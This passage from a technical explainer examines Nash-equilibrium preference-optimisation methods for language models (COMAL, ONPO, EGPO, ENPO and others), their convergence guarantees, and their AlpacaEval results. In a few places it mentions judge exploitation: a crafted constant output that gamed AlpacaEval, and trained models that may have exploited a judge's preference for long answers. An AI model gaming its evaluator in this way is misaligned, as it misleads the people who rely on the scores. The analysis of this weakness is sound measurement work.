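Suppose 70% of people prefer response a to response b, and the reference policy gives a 20% of the time and b 80%. The Nash policy of the original game always answers a. In the regularised game, a's win rate is 0.2 higher than b's against any opponent, so the equilibrium odds are

π(a)/π(b) = 0.25 · exp(0.2/τ).

With τ = 0.1, the odds of answering a are 1.85 to 1, so the policy answers a about 65% of the time. A policy that always answers a beats it in 0.65 × 0.5 + 0.35 × 0.7 = 57% of comparisons.

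| τ | Probability of a at equilibrium | Win rate of always answering a |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.23 | 65% |
| 0.2 | 0.40 | 62% |
| 0.1 | 0.65 | 57% |
| 0.05 | 0.93 | 51% |

When τ is above about 0.144, the policy gives the less popular answer more often than the popular one.

A general limit on the bias follows from the definition of the equilibrium, π*. It scores at least 1/2 in the regularised game against an opponent who always answers y, and that opponent's KL divergence from μ is log(1/μ(y)). Rearranging gives

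P(y ≻ π*) ≤ 1/2 + τ · log(1/μ(y)).

The responses that can exploit the policy most are therefore those that the reference policy rarely gives. Every long response is rare in this sense. If the reference policy gives each token of a 100-token response a probability of 50%, log(1/μ(y)) is about 69, and τ must be below 0.00015 to guarantee that the response wins no more than 51% of the time. The guarantees for Nash-MD are very weak at such a small τ.

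### Moving the anchor

A developer can keep a larger penalty and still remove the bias by updating the reference policy. MPO (Wang and colleagues) and COMAL (Liu and colleagues) both solve the regularised game, make its solution the new reference policy, and repeat.

In the example with τ = 0.1, each repetition multiplies the odds of a by e², or about 7.4. The probability of a rises from 20% to 65%, then 93%, then 99%, and the win rate of always answering a against the resulting policy falls to 57%, 51.4% and 50.2%. With only two responses, three repetitions have the same effect as solving one game with a third of the penalty. But repetition keeps τ fixed, so no game is harder to solve than the first.

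The method also works when preferences form a cycle. Call the current anchor m and the solution of the game around it m′. The equilibrium formula gives

m′(y) = m(y) · exp(P(y ≻ m′)/τ) / Z.

Averaging the logarithm over responses from m′, which beats itself half the time, shows that log Z = 1/(2τ) − KL(m′ ‖ m). Substituting this into the KL divergence from a Nash policy π* of the original game gives

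KL(π* ‖ m′) = KL(π* ‖ m) − [P(π* ≻ m′) − 1/2]/τ − KL(m′ ‖ m).

The bracket cannot be negative, because π* wins at least half the time against every policy. The last term is positive unless the anchor has stopped moving. Each repetition therefore brings the anchor closer to π*.

The formula for m′ looks almost the same as a multiplicative weights update with step size 1/τ, except that it uses win rates against the new policy. Multiplicative weights uses win rates against the old policy, which makes log Z large enough to push the policy outwards. In the earlier cycle, where A always beats B, B always beats C and C always beats A, each repetition at τ = 0.2 removes about two thirds of the remaining KL divergence when the anchor is near the equilibrium. A developer can't apply the formula directly because m′ appears on both sides, so finding m′ requires solving a whole game. Optimisation researchers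 call this a proximal point method. Liu and colleagues note that similar schemes had already helped to train game-playing programs.

Both teams prove that the latest policy converges to a Nash policy of the original game, but neither gives a rate. The COMAL theorem assumes exact solutions and a Nash policy that gives positive probability to every response the starting model can produce. Every such response, even gibberish from a language model, must then win exactly half its comparisons with that policy. The example with a and b violates this assumption about the Nash policy, because its only Nash policy never answers b. The identity above doesn't need the assumption, so the anchor still gets closer to π*.

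### Tests of moving anchors

In the three-response simulation where repeated DPO and IPO cycled, Liu and colleagues also tested INPO and COMAL. The Nash policy gives the responses probabilities of 4/11, 3/11 and 4/11. COMAL converged to it, while INPO settled at a different point. The results were the same when the methods learned from sampled comparisons, but they drew enough samples in each round to make the updates practically exact.

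They also continued the training runs of Qwen2-1.5B described earlier, in which each pass through the prompts took six rounds. COMAL was identical to INPO for the first two passes and then moved the anchor. It kept improving until the sixth pass, while INPO began to worsen after the fifth. COMAL's best version won 55.9% of comparisons against the best version from repeated IPO and 55.2% against the best from INPO with small steps.

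COMAL won only 51.3% of 805 comparisons against INPO with large steps, which shared its early training, and that lead is well within sampling error. The experiment also reduced COMAL's step size when the anchor moved, so the smaller steps could explain some of its later stability. The preference model that supplied the training labels also judged the comparisons, so its quirks could have raised the scores of every trained model.

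Wang and colleagues trained a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model for three rounds on prompts about safety. GPT-4o preferred its answers to the starting model's in 52% of comparisons after one round and 80% after three. A model trained on the same number of prompts without self-play won 30% of comparisons and tied 54%. A version that moved the anchor clearly outperformed one that kept it fixed. The theory predicts this, but a moving anchor also lets the model move farther from its starting point, which could improve safety scores whether or not the policy gets closer to an equilibrium.

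The language-model version of MPO also differs from the algorithm in the theorem. To save memory, it uses the anchor as the opponent and replaces both together. Between replacements, the policy therefore trains against a frozen opponent. If each round runs to convergence, it finds

m′(y) ∝ m(y) · exp(P(y ≻ m)/τ),

which is exactly a multiplicative weights update. With cyclic preferences, this version would circle the equilibrium like any other use of multiplicative weights. The safety experiments can't reveal this, because they measure a single quality on which answers probably have a fairly consistent order.

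### Predicting the next opponent

Optimistic methods approximate the win rates against the new policy instead of solving a game to find them. Zhang, Yu and colleagues, in *Improving LLM General Preference Alignment via Optimistic Online Mirror Descent*, introduced one such method in 2025, called ONPO. It keeps an auxiliary policy q alongside the policy π and updates them in turn:

- π_t(y) ∝ q_t(y) · exp(η · P(y ≻ π_{t−1}))
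- q_{t+1}(y) ∝ q_t(y) · exp(η · P(y ≻ π_t))

The first line uses the last round's win rates as a forecast of this round's. The second applies the actual win rates once they are available. Eliminating q gives a single rule:

π_{t+1}(y) ∝ π_t(y) · exp(η · [2P(y ≻ π_t) − P(y ≻ π_{t−1})]).

If a response's win rate fell from 0.60 to 0.55 in the last round, the optimistic update treats it as 0.50. The policy therefore starts to change direction before the response becomes a bad choice. Near the equilibrium of the cycle with η = 1, an ordinary multiplicative weights update raises the KL divergence by about 8%, while an optimistic update lowers it by about 9%. An unregularised extra-gradient update lowers it by about 8% but requires measuring win rates twice.

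For language models, Zhang and colleagues reuse the INPO loss without the fixed reference policy. In each round, they minimise the loss twice on the same labelled pairs, once for each policy, so the method needs no extra comparisons.

The duality gap of ONPO's average policy shrinks as 1/T in every preference game, compared with 1/√T for ordinary self-play. An optimistic learner's regret depends on its forecast errors, which here are the changes in win rates between rounds. In self-play, win rates change only when the policy does. The regret bound also contains a negative term that grows with changes in the policy, and for a small enough step size this term cancels the forecast errors. The total regret then stays below a constant, so the average regret falls as 1/T.

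Zhang and colleagues state the bound as 4√D/T, where D is the largest possible KL divergence from the starting policy. The square root cannot be right when D is large. Suppose response a always beats response b, but the starting policy gives a with probability e^(−100), so D = 100. At their step size of 1/2, each update multiplies the odds of a by e^(1/4). After 200 rounds a is still extremely rare, so a policy that always answers a beats the average policy almost every time, and the gap is about 1. The stated bound is only 0.2. The standard argument gives about 4D/T, which keeps the 1/T rate.

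With this correction, the best opponent's win rate against the average policy is guaranteed to fall to 51% within about 220 rounds when there are three equally likely responses, compared with about 5,500 rounds for multiplicative weights. In the earlier example of 100-token responses, the figures are about 216,000 and 5.4 million rounds. Neither guarantee applies to a run of three rounds.

### When the latest policy converges quickly

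ONPO uses the same update as optimistic multiplicative weights (OMWU), an older algorithm from game theory. Its latest policy can also converge to the equilibrium of the original game at a linear rate. Zhang and colleagues derive this from a 2020 analysis by Wei and colleagues, assuming that the Nash policy is unique and η is at most 1/8. Each round multiplies the error by a factor that depends on the game and may be extremely close to 1.

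Chen and colleagues' paper on unregularised convergence shows how close to zero the guaranteed fraction of the error removed per round can be. Let p be the smallest probability that the Nash policy gives to any of n responses. In the 2020 analysis, the guaranteed fraction contains the factor exp(−3(ln n)/p), which is about 10^(−600) for 100 equally likely responses. Chen and colleagues' analysis replaces this factor with p³, which is 10^(−6) in the same case.

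Chen and colleagues' theorem, like the one for COMAL, requires a Nash policy that gives every response a positive probability, though the policy need not be unique. If the number of responses is even, such a policy exists only when the win rates satisfy an exact equation, so a tiny change in them usually means that no such policy exists. It is hard to see why the assumption would hold for a language model, though Chen and colleagues call it natural.

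The linear rate also starts only after a burn-in period. In a cyclic game, a policy that starts with nearly all its probability on one response swings between responses before its error falls steadily. The proof shows that rare responses recover exponentially fast when they are needed, so the swings eventually end. But the bound on the burn-in contains the factor n²/p⁶, which is at least n⁸ because p cannot exceed 1/n. For 100 responses, that factor is at least 10^16.

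The convergence rate of OMWU's latest policy has to depend on the game. As Chen and colleagues note, Cai and colleagues proved in 2024 that this policy can converge arbitrarily slowly, even when each player has only two options. The 1/T guarantee for the average policy holds regardless of the game.

### Choosing a small penalty in advance

The remaining approach is to solve one regularised game with a penalty small enough for the desired accuracy. Zhou and colleagues do this with EGPO, whose extra-gradient update first computes a trial policy π̃ and then uses it as the opponent:

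- π̃(y) ∝ π_t(y)^(1−ητ) · μ(y)^(ητ) · exp(η · P(y ≻ π_t))
- π_{t+1}(y) ∝ π_t(y)^(1−ητ) · μ(y)^(ητ) · exp(η · P(y ≻ π̃))

To keep every opponent's win rate below 1/2 + ε when the reference policy gives n responses equal probability, τ has to be about ε/ln n, because the bound on the bias derived above is τ · ln n. Extra-gradient methods remove a fraction of the error proportional to τ in each round, so they need a number of rounds proportional to ln n/ε, apart from logarithmic factors. A linear rate in the regularised game therefore becomes a 1/ε rate in the original one. For EGPO, the published bound also grows with n itself.

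In Nash Mirror Prox, which Tiapkin and colleagues designed without this drawback, each of the two steps maximises the win rate minus two penalties, one for leaving μ and one for leaving π_t, without approximating either. The result is

π(y) ∝ [μ(y)^τ · π_t(y)^(1/2) · exp(P(y ≻ opponent))]^(1/(τ+1/2)),

where the opponent is π_t in the first step and the trial policy in the second. The exponent on the win rate is close to 2 however small τ is, compared with at most about 4τ for online mirror descent.

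With a uniform reference policy and a suitable τ, Nash Mirror Prox is guaranteed to reach accuracy ε in the original game after

(8 · ln n/ε) · ln(8 · ln n/ε) rounds.

For three responses and ε = 0.01, Nash Mirror Prox needs about 6,000 rounds. For the 100-token example it needs about 12 million, while multiplicative weights needs 5.4 million for its average policy. At ε = 0.001, Nash Mirror Prox needs 138 million and multiplicative weights needs 540 million, so the faster rate saves rounds only at high accuracy. However, a developer can deploy the final policy from Nash Mirror Prox on its own.

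### Updates to a neural network

All these rates assume that a developer can set the probability of every response exactly. INPO, SPPO, MPO and ONPO define each new policy as the one that minimises a loss. Zhou and colleagues object that real training takes only a few gradient steps towards that minimum, and the resulting errors carry over into later rounds. They instead implement EGPO with single gradient steps on a version of the online IPO loss. These steps reproduce the theoretical update when each response has its own parameter.

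Tiapkin and colleagues calculated how much error Nash Mirror Prox can tolerate. If each step gets all log-probabilities right to within δ, up to a common constant, the final policy is accurate to within 4√δ/τ in the regularised game. An accuracy of 0.01 at τ = 0.1 would require δ of about 6 × 10^(−8). Policy gradient can, according to their analysis, reach any such δ with large enough batches, but no one trains a language model that precisely.

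The 2026 paper by Tiapkin and colleagues starts from parametrised policies instead. Its convergence proof for self-play also covers online IPO, whose original paper identified only the fixed point.

The second anchor can be implemented as a third model, the target, kept alongside the current policy and the reference. Each gradient step rewards beating the current policy and penalises distance from the target and the reference. The target's weights then move a fraction κ of the way towards the current policy's weights. With κ = 0.1, the target lags by roughly ten gradient steps, so those ten steps together approximate one proximal update.

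On small random games with cyclic preferences, this version, with κ shrinking over time, did no better than online IPO after 500 steps but beat every other method from about 1,000 steps on. EGPO was less stable there than its theory suggests, because the policy was a neural network. Tiapkin and colleagues also fine-tuned Gemma-2B. The version with a target model won 53.8% of comparisons against the same method without one, 52.9% against online IPO and 64.0% against Nash-MD. The first two margins are small but larger than the sampling error, so the second anchor helped, at least according to the pairwise judge.

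### When training must discover the preferences

Nan and colleagues built a game with only three responses to show that INPO can need exponentially many samples. Response a always beats b, b always beats c, and a and c tie. The reference policy gives b almost every time, and a and c with probability e^(−1/(4τ)) each.

INPO draws both responses in a pair from its current policy, so at first it compares b with b. Such a pair has the same loss under every policy, so training on it doesn't change the policy. At τ = 0.01, the equilibrium of the regularised game gives response a about 78% of the time, c 21% and b 1%. But the chance that a single sample from the reference policy is a or c is about 3 in 100 billion. Halving τ squares the number of samples needed to find a or c.

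The reference policy in this example changes with τ. For a fixed reference policy, the time needed to find a rare response depends on that response's probability and not directly on the penalty. A weaker penalty allows rarer responses to matter at equilibrium, because the equilibrium can multiply the reference policy's odds by up to e^(1/τ). The exponential time therefore applies to the worst reference policy for each τ.

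ENPO, the remedy of Nan and colleagues, searches for such responses in three stages per round:

1. Sample pairs with one response from an earlier policy and one from an *explorer* policy. Estimate each response's win rate by comparing it with fresh samples from the current policy.
2. Fit the mirror descent update to all the pairs collected so far. An extra term rewards the new policy for keeping its own recent responses likely, which prevents large jumps.
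3. Choose the next explorer. This is the policy whose responses would best distinguish the new policy from some alternative that the existing data cannot yet rule out.

In the three-response game, comparing *b* with *b* cannot distinguish two policies that treat *a* differently, so the third stage favours explorers that produce *a* or *c*.

With high probability, ENPO's total regret after T rounds grows roughly as √T, without a factor exponential in 1/τ. The guarantee is for the regularised game and applies to the average policy or the best one from the run. It assumes a finite set of candidate policies that contains nearly every exact update, and the bound includes a measure of how hard that set is to explore. Round t takes about t³ comparisons, so 100 rounds would take about 26 million. A variant, BENPO, reduces the regret to roughly log T, but it has to fit an explicit preference model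 and solve a minimax problem every round.

The table compares the guarantees, leaving out logarithmic factors. For the original game, ε is the amount by which the best opponent's win rate exceeds 50%. For the regularised game, it is the corresponding advantage after penalties.

| Method | Preferences | Game | Policy covered | Rounds to reach ε | Main condition |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multiplicative weights | Exact | Original | Average | 1/ε² | None |
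| ONPO | Exact | Original | Average | 1/ε | None |
| ONPO or OMWU | Exact | Original | Latest | log(1/ε) after a burn-in | A unique Nash policy, or one that uses every response |
| MPO | Exact | Original | Latest | No rate | Accurate solution of each anchored game |
| COMAL | Exact | Original | Latest | No rate | Exact solutions and a Nash policy that uses every response |
| EGPO, Nash Mirror Prox | Exact | Original | Latest | 1/ε | τ chosen in proportion to ε |
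| INPO | Sampled | Regularised | Latest | Can need about e^(1/(4τ)) samples | Worst-case game |
| ENPO | Sampled | Regularised | Average or best | 1/ε² | Finite policy set and a search for the explorer |
| BENPO | Sampled | Regularised | Average or best | 1/ε | Finite set of preference models and a minimax solver |

### Exploration on a language model

ENPO searches every candidate policy for an explorer, which is impossible for a language model. Nan and colleagues therefore tested DENPO, which replaces the search with an approximation that needs less compute. They trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct for three rounds of 20,000 prompts and repeated each run three times.

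At the default step size of η = 133, INPO and DENPO had similar length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2.0 (53.7% and 52.0%), with GPT-4o mini as the judge. When the researchers made the steps eight times larger and the KL penalty four times weaker, INPO fell to 30.2%, below the untrained model's 34.8%, and DENPO rose to 58.3%. With GPT-4 Turbo as the judge, DENPO's best score was only 2.1 points above INPO's.

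DENPO clearly tolerates large steps better, but this could be due to the term that keeps the policy close to its recent responses as much as to the exploration. The training labels also came from a reward model that scores each response separately, so the preferences contained no cycles. The experiment supports DENPO as a training method, but it doesn't test whether DENPO finds the equilibrium of a game whose preferences no single score can describe.

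## How much do these methods improve language models?

In experiments from 2024, SPPO, DNO and INPO raised small language models' scores on AlpacaEval 2.0, an automated test of chat quality, by 11 to 27 percentage points. Repeated DPO, which is not designed to solve a game, produced between 45% and 81% of the same improvement from the same starting model. The rest could come from the game formulation or from differences in tuning and in the loss.

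### What AlpacaEval 2.0 measures

AlpacaEval 2.0 has 805 prompts. For each one, a judge compares the model's answer with a reference answer. By default, OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo is the judge and also writes the reference answers. Such judges tend to favour longer answers, so the length-controlled win rate uses a regression to estimate what the win rate would be if both answers were equally long. Tsai and colleagues note that, in the default setup, this score ranks models almost exactly as human voters do on Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare anonymous answers.

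The test is cheap to run but narrow. Zheng and colleagues, cited by Tsai and colleagues, scored 86.5% with a program that returned the same specially crafted text for every prompt. The test can also rank models oddly when no one is trying to game it. An 8-billion-parameter model that Zhang and colleagues trained with INPO scored 42.6%, well above the 34.4% of Llama 3 70B. But the larger model led by 41.1% to 37.8% on Arena-Hard, a set of 500 technical problems, and it also led on MT-Bench, where GPT-4 grades answers out of 10.

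### The headline results of 2024

GPT-4 Turbo was both the opponent and the judge for all the scores below, which are length-controlled.

| Method | Starting model | Source of training preferences | Prompts | Score before | Score after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SPPO | Mistral 7B Instruct v0.2 | PairRM, a pairwise model with 0.4 billion parameters | About 60,000 | 17.1% | 28.5% |
| SPPO | Llama 3 8B Instruct | PairRM | About 60,000 | 22.9% | 38.8% |
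| DNO-Prct | Orca-2.5, a fine-tuned Mistral 7B | GPT-4 Turbo, which also supplied answers | About 600,000 | 10.8% | 33.1% |
| INPO | A fine-tuned Llama 3 8B | A pairwise model with 8 billion parameters | A new set in each of three rounds | 16.0% | 42.6% |

The scores in this table can't be used to rank the methods, because almost everything else differs between the rows too, including the starting model. Zhang and colleagues also applied INPO to Llama 3 8B Instruct, which Meta had already trained on preferences. That model rose from 24.8% to 41.8%, a gain of 17.0 points, compared with 26.6 for the model in the table. Changing the starting model therefore changed INPO's gain by almost 10 points, about the same as the difference between the final scores of INPO and DNO-Prct.

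DNO-Prct had ten times as many prompts as SPPO and ran for six rounds instead of three. It reached 22.6% when trained on only the 60,000 prompts in UltraFeedback, which SPPO also used. The same model served as its teacher and judge, whereas SPPO and INPO used smaller models to choose between the policy's own responses.

Methods that don't use a game can also score highly, so a high score is not evidence that a game is needed. Tsai and colleagues point out that Meng and colleagues reached 44.7% in 2024 by training Llama 3 8B Instruct with SimPO, a variant of DPO that uses neither a reference policy nor a game.

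### An independent test of DNO-Prct

Tsai and colleagues, then at the chip-design software company Synopsys, rebuilt DNO-Prct from its published description. They ran the experiments in the second half of 2024, but their paper did not appear until November 2026. They knew of no earlier independent re-implementation.

They trained Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and Mistral 7B Instruct v0.1 for three rounds, with each round using a third of the UltraFeedback prompts. GPT-4o replaced GPT-4 Turbo as teacher and annotator. They evaluated the models on the AlpacaEval prompts against two opponents, GPT-4o and the older GPT-4-0613, with GPT-4o as the judge. These scores are therefore not comparable with those in the previous table.

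| Model | Length-controlled, against GPT-4o | Raw, against GPT-4o | Length-controlled, against GPT-4-0613 | Average length (characters) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, before training | 31.7% | 35.5% | 49.6% | 2,237 |
| After round 1 | 39.0% | 43.0% | 61.4% | 3,281 |
| After round 2 | 41.6% | 44.7% | 64.9% | 3,626 |
| After round 3 | 45.3% | 48.3% | 70.2% | 3,786 |
| Llama 3.1 70B, for comparison | 41.4% | 39.9% | 55.2% | 1,873 |
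| Mistral 7B, before training | 6.8% | 5.5% | 18.4% | 1,375 |
| After round 1 | 9.9% | 10.6% | 33.6% | 2,424 |
| After round 2 | 13.6% | 13.5% | 38.7% | 5,365 |
| After round 3 | 18.4% | 18.5% | 38.2% | 7,506 |
| Mixtral 8x7B, for comparison | 23.1% | 18.8% | 41.8% | 1,464 |

Both models improved substantially, so DNO-Prct does not depend on the original team's starting model. The final Llama model won 388 of 805 comparisons with GPT-4o, lost 416 and tied one. It scored higher than Llama 3.1 70B, though Tsai and colleagues did not compare the two directly.

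GPT-4o's ratings during training show a similar trend. In the first round, it gave the Llama model's answers an average of 3.28 out of 6 and its own answers 4.86. By the third round, the Llama model's average was 0.26 points above GPT-4o's, partly because GPT-4o's had fallen to 4.26. The prompts differed between rounds, and GPT-4o rated all the answers side by side, so an answer's score may partly depend on the others it was rated with.

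A run took 35 to 45 hours on four A100 GPUs and required about 126,000 calls to GPT-4o, with one call to answer each prompt and another to rate the candidates.

### Replacing GPT-4o as the annotator

Tsai and colleagues also had larger open-weight models rate the responses. With Llama 3.1 70B as the annotator, the 8B model reached 40.1% against GPT-4o, achieving 62% of the gain it made with GPT-4o's ratings. With the 123B Mistral Large 2, the Mistral model reached 16.3%, achieving 82% of the gain. Most of that gain came in the first round.

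A developer can therefore run the rating step without a proprietary model. The experiment does not show that the whole procedure can run without one, because Tsai and colleagues did not record which model supplied the teacher's answers in these runs.

### Which parts of the procedure matter

In separate runs on Llama 3.1 8B, Tsai and colleagues removed or changed one part of DNO-Prct at a time. *Look-back* means reusing training pairs from earlier rounds.

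| Version | Length-controlled, against GPT-4o | Raw, against GPT-4o | Average length (characters) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full procedure | 43.9% | 41.8% | 5,324 |
| No teacher answers | 37.0% | 40.9% | 2,648 |
| Teacher's answer always counts as better | 35.2% | 42.0% | 3,207 |
| Only pairs in which the teacher's answer won | 38.0% | 38.6% | 4,802 |
| No look-back | 35.0% | 41.6% | 2,489 |

Every change lowered the length-controlled score by 6 to 9 points. The version without look-back started from a different, fine-tuned model, but it also scored 9.9 points below a run with look-back that started from that same model. Tsai and colleagues suggest that without old pairs, the model may return to behaviors that earlier rounds had discouraged, but they did not check its answers for this.

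Other choices mattered less. Sampling one, three, five or seven responses per prompt gave scores between 43.9% and 46.0%, with no trend, even though the number of training pairs rose from 6,700 to 68,800. The minimum rating gap also had little effect, as described earlier.

The differences between versions are hard to interpret because Tsai and colleagues trained each version only once. One run in their rating-gap experiment used the same gap as the full procedure but scored 37.7%, 6 points lower. It had its own training scripts and a cap on the number of steps, but these supposedly minor differences, together with chance, lowered the score as much as removing some of the main components did. In the initial search, the choice between two learning rates also changed win rates against GPT-4-0613 by 5 to 10 points.

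### Longer answers and a friendly judge

In the last table, removing either teacher answers or look-back lowered the length-controlled win rate but hardly changed the raw one. Almost all the apparent benefit of these components therefore comes from the length adjustment.

That adjustment is supposed to remove the advantage of long answers. Here it raised the score of the full procedure, which had the longest answers on average, by 2 points, and lowered the scores of the three versions with the shortest answers by 4 to 7 points. This may be because a few extremely long answers inflated the average. In the main Llama run, for example, answers averaged 3,786 characters, but the median was 2,796, and about 5% of answers reached or nearly reached the generation limit.

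The results for the baseline trained with ordinary DPO on fixed data are even harder to explain. Its answers were about as long as the untrained Llama model's, yet against GPT-4-0613 its length-controlled score was 17 points higher and its raw score was 8 points lower. Given such results, an improvement in one score is weak evidence unless the other also improves. The evidence from the main Llama run is stronger because both scores rose in every round against both opponents.

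Mistral's answers became more than five times as long. The training had no length control, and Tsai and colleagues did not check whether AlpacaEval's length adjustment works for such long answers. They acknowledge that one would expect this growth if the model were exploiting the judge, though it does not prove that the model did so.

A further problem is that GPT-4o both supplied training answers and judged the trained models. Its own answer was the preferred one in 23% to 67% of each round's new training pairs. Tsai and colleagues cite research by Li and colleagues on *preference leakage*, the tendency of a judge to favour models trained on data from the judge itself or from a related model. The average leakage score was about 24% when the judge and the data source were the same model, and 3% to 9% when they belonged to the same family. Those figures come from other settings, so they cannot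 be used to correct the scores GPT-4o gave here.

The runs with open-weight annotators only partly address the concern. The Llama model gained 8.4 points with Llama 3.1 70B's ratings and 13.6 with GPT-4o's. GPT-4o's ratings may have been better, or they may have trained the model to write in a style that GPT-4o then scored highly as a judge. The study had no human raters, who could have helped separate these explanations.

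### How much comes from the game?

The best evidence of how much these methods improve language models comes from experiments that apply DPO and a game-based method to the same starting model. Results from DNO-Prct don't provide this evidence, because DNO-Prct is a form of repeated DPO.

Wu and colleagues trained Mistral 7B with SPPO, repeated DPO and repeated IPO, using the same prompts and preference model. Zhang and colleagues compared INPO, SPPO and repeated DPO on two versions of Llama 3 8B. Wu, Huang and colleagues (2025) made a more recent comparison in *Multiplayer Nash Preference Optimization*, with Gemma 2 9B as the starting model and GPT-5 mini as the judge. The table gives length-controlled AlpacaEval scores. Its last column is DPO's gain divided by that of the better of the two game-based methods.

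| Comparison | Start | DPO | SPPO | INPO | DPO's share of the gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wu and colleagues, Mistral 7B | 17.1% | 22.3% | 28.5% | – | 45% |
| Same, with a DPO model from the company Snorkel | 17.1% | 26.4% | 28.5% | – | 81% |
| Zhang and colleagues, fine-tuned Llama 3 8B | 16.0% | 28.5% | 32.8% | 42.6% | 47% |
| Zhang and colleagues, Llama 3 8B Instruct | 24.8% | 35.4% | 39.2% | 41.8% | 62% |
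| Wu, Huang and colleagues, Gemma 2 9B | 50.2% | 54.4% | 56.0% | 56.1% | 71% |

The game-based methods scored higher in every comparison, but the margins varied widely. The first two rows show how much the margin depends on who trains the baseline. Snorkel had also run three rounds of DPO from the same Mistral model, with the same preference model and the same division of the prompts. Against Snorkel's model, SPPO's lead fell from 6.2 points to 2.1. With 805 prompts, the standard error of a raw win rate is nearly 2 points, so that 2.1-point lead and INPO's 1.7-point lead over DPO on Gemma could both be due to chance.

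On Arena-Hard, the starting Gemma model scored 45.0%, compared with 45.6% after training with DPO, 43.9% with SPPO, and 48.0% with INPO. INPO's advantage therefore appears on more than one benchmark, but SPPO's does not in this comparison.

The answers from SPPO and from the DPO model that Wu and colleagues trained themselves had almost the same average length (2,163 and 2,189 characters), so length does not explain SPPO's lead. SPPO also preserved other abilities better. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems, repeated DPO reduced accuracy from 41.9% to 32.3%, while accuracy after SPPO was 42.7%. Zhang and colleagues found no comparable advantage when they started from Llama 3 8B Instruct. Its average score on six academic benchmarks was 57.8% before training, 57.2% after DPO, 57.5% after SPPO and 57.9% after INPO.

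### A better loss or a better objective?

A method can beat DPO even if it gains nothing from a game's ability to represent cyclic preferences. Zhang and colleagues ran both DPO and INPO with two sources of preferences, a reward model and a pairwise preference model. All four runs started from the fine-tuned Llama 3 8B.

| Source of preferences | AlpacaEval, DPO | AlpacaEval, INPO | Arena-Hard, DPO | Arena-Hard, INPO |
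|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model | 28.3% | 37.6% | 24.2% | 34.7% |
| Pairwise preference model | 28.5% | 42.6% | 29.6% | 37.8% |

When the reward model supplied the preferences, INPO beat DPO by about 9 points on AlpacaEval and 10 on Arena-Hard. Preferences derived from scores cannot form cycles, so this lead cannot come from handling cyclic preferences better. It may come from INPO's squared loss, which has a finite target, unlike DPO's loss. It may also come from tuning, since Zhang and colleagues tried five step sizes for INPO but took their DPO setup from a published recipe.

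If INPO could also use information that no score can represent, the pairwise model should help it more than it helps DPO. This happened on AlpacaEval, where the pairwise model added 5.0 points for INPO and 0.2 for DPO, but not on Arena-Hard, where it added 3.1 for INPO and 5.4 for DPO. A simpler explanation for the improvement is that the pairwise model was more accurate, as Zhang and colleagues note it had been in earlier tests.

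The results for repeated IPO also suggest that the choice of loss matters more than the choice of game. SPPO and repeated IPO both approximate multiplicative weights on the same unregularised game. In Wu and colleagues' experiments, SPPO improved in every round and finished at 28.5%, while IPO fell from 23.8% after the first round to 20.1% after the third, below DPO. (The paper's text gives IPO's best score as 25.45%, which does not match its table.) SPPO's final score was further from IPO's than from DPO's.

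Wu and colleagues found that the final IPO model beat the final SPPO model when judged by PairRM, the preference model used in training. A Nash policy never loses more than half of its comparisons, so the SPPO model was not a Nash policy of the game it was trained on. Wu and colleagues attribute IPO's win to PairRM's preference for long answers, which IPO exploited more. If they are right, SPPO did better on AlpacaEval partly because it was less successfully optimized for PairRM's preferences.

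### Fresh data and stronger teachers

Fresh responses from the current policy probably account for much of these methods' advantage over training on a fixed data set. Tsai and colleagues cite two studies that support this view, and neither study's finding depends on treating training as a game. In 2024, Tang and colleagues found that the coverage and quality of the data could not explain why online training works better than offline training, and they pointed to sampling from the current policy as the deciding factor. In 2025, Lanchantin and colleagues found that updating the model that generates responses only every few steps worked about as well as updating it continuously, and much better than never updating it.

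Estimates of the value of fresh data vary across the experiments with DNO-Prct. In the original experiments with 60,000 prompts, ordinary DPO on fixed data achieved about three quarters of DNO-Prct's length-controlled gain. In Tsai and colleagues' experiments, it achieved 39% of the gain against GPT-4o and 82% against GPT-4-0613. The 82% figure includes the puzzling result described above, in which the raw score fell.

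Fresh data alone produced only part of DNO-Prct's gain. Without the teacher's answers, the Llama model learned from GPT-4o's ratings of its own new responses and reached 37.0%, the same as ordinary DPO on fixed data. That was 5.3 points above the untrained model, compared with 12.2 for the full procedure. By this measure, the teacher's answers accounted for more than half of the improvement, although by raw score they added almost nothing. Tsai and colleagues propose testing whether the repeated rounds add anything by training once on the pairs from the first round, with the same number of updates as the full procedure, but they did not run this test.

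SPPO and INPO improved their models without using answers from a stronger teacher model. But both relied on a separate preference model, so neither result shows that a model can improve by self-play alone.

### Has anyone tested cyclic preferences?

Several of the experiments described earlier did, but only on a small scale, with simulated robots, small games or one-word answers.

The benchmark experiments in this section did not measure whether the methods help more when preferences are cyclic. Tsai and colleagues say so about their own study. PairRM and the pairwise model in the INPO experiments can produce cycles, but the papers do not report how often this happened or whether SPPO and INPO gained more on prompts where it did. Wu, Huang and colleagues obtained their training signal from reward models, and any single reward model gives preferences without cycles.

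*Beyond Bradley-Terry Models* (2024) describes four sets of cyclic preferences, each with 216 to 363 examples, built from UltraFeedback's ratings for honesty, helpfulness and other qualities. The cycles come from comparing different pairs of responses on different qualities. For example, response A might beat B on honesty and B beat C on helpfulness, while C beats A on honesty. Because these cycles are artificial, researchers could use them to test whether a method handles cycles, but not to measure how often people's preferences contain them.

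AlpacaEval is also poorly suited to detecting the theoretical benefit of these methods. It measures a model's win rate against one fixed set of reference answers, while a Nash policy's guarantee concerns the worst possible opponent. To test that guarantee, researchers would need to train new opponents to beat each finished model, then compare how often those opponents win.

### Use in released models

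In the experiments with SPPO, DNO-Prct and INPO, researchers trained open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. The papers give no evidence that any developer has used these methods to train a commercial assistant or another major released model. Researchers at Google DeepMind and Tencent helped develop Nash-MD, online IPO and INPO, but that does not show that either company trains its products this way.

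It is easier to tell that a model was trained with DPO than with Nash learning, because some developers put "DPO" in the model's name. For example, Wu, Huang and colleagues used 70-billion-parameter versions of Tulu 2 and Tulu 3 with "DPO" in their names for comparison. Comparable evidence for Nash learning would be a developer's technical report that names the method and describes the preference model and the training rounds.

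## Where does the preference model come from, and what happens when it is wrong?

Nash learning looks for a policy that wins according to a preference model, so the model's mistakes can affect which policy it finds. Developers usually fine-tune a model to compare pairs of responses, use a small ready-made one, or prompt a strong language model to judge them.

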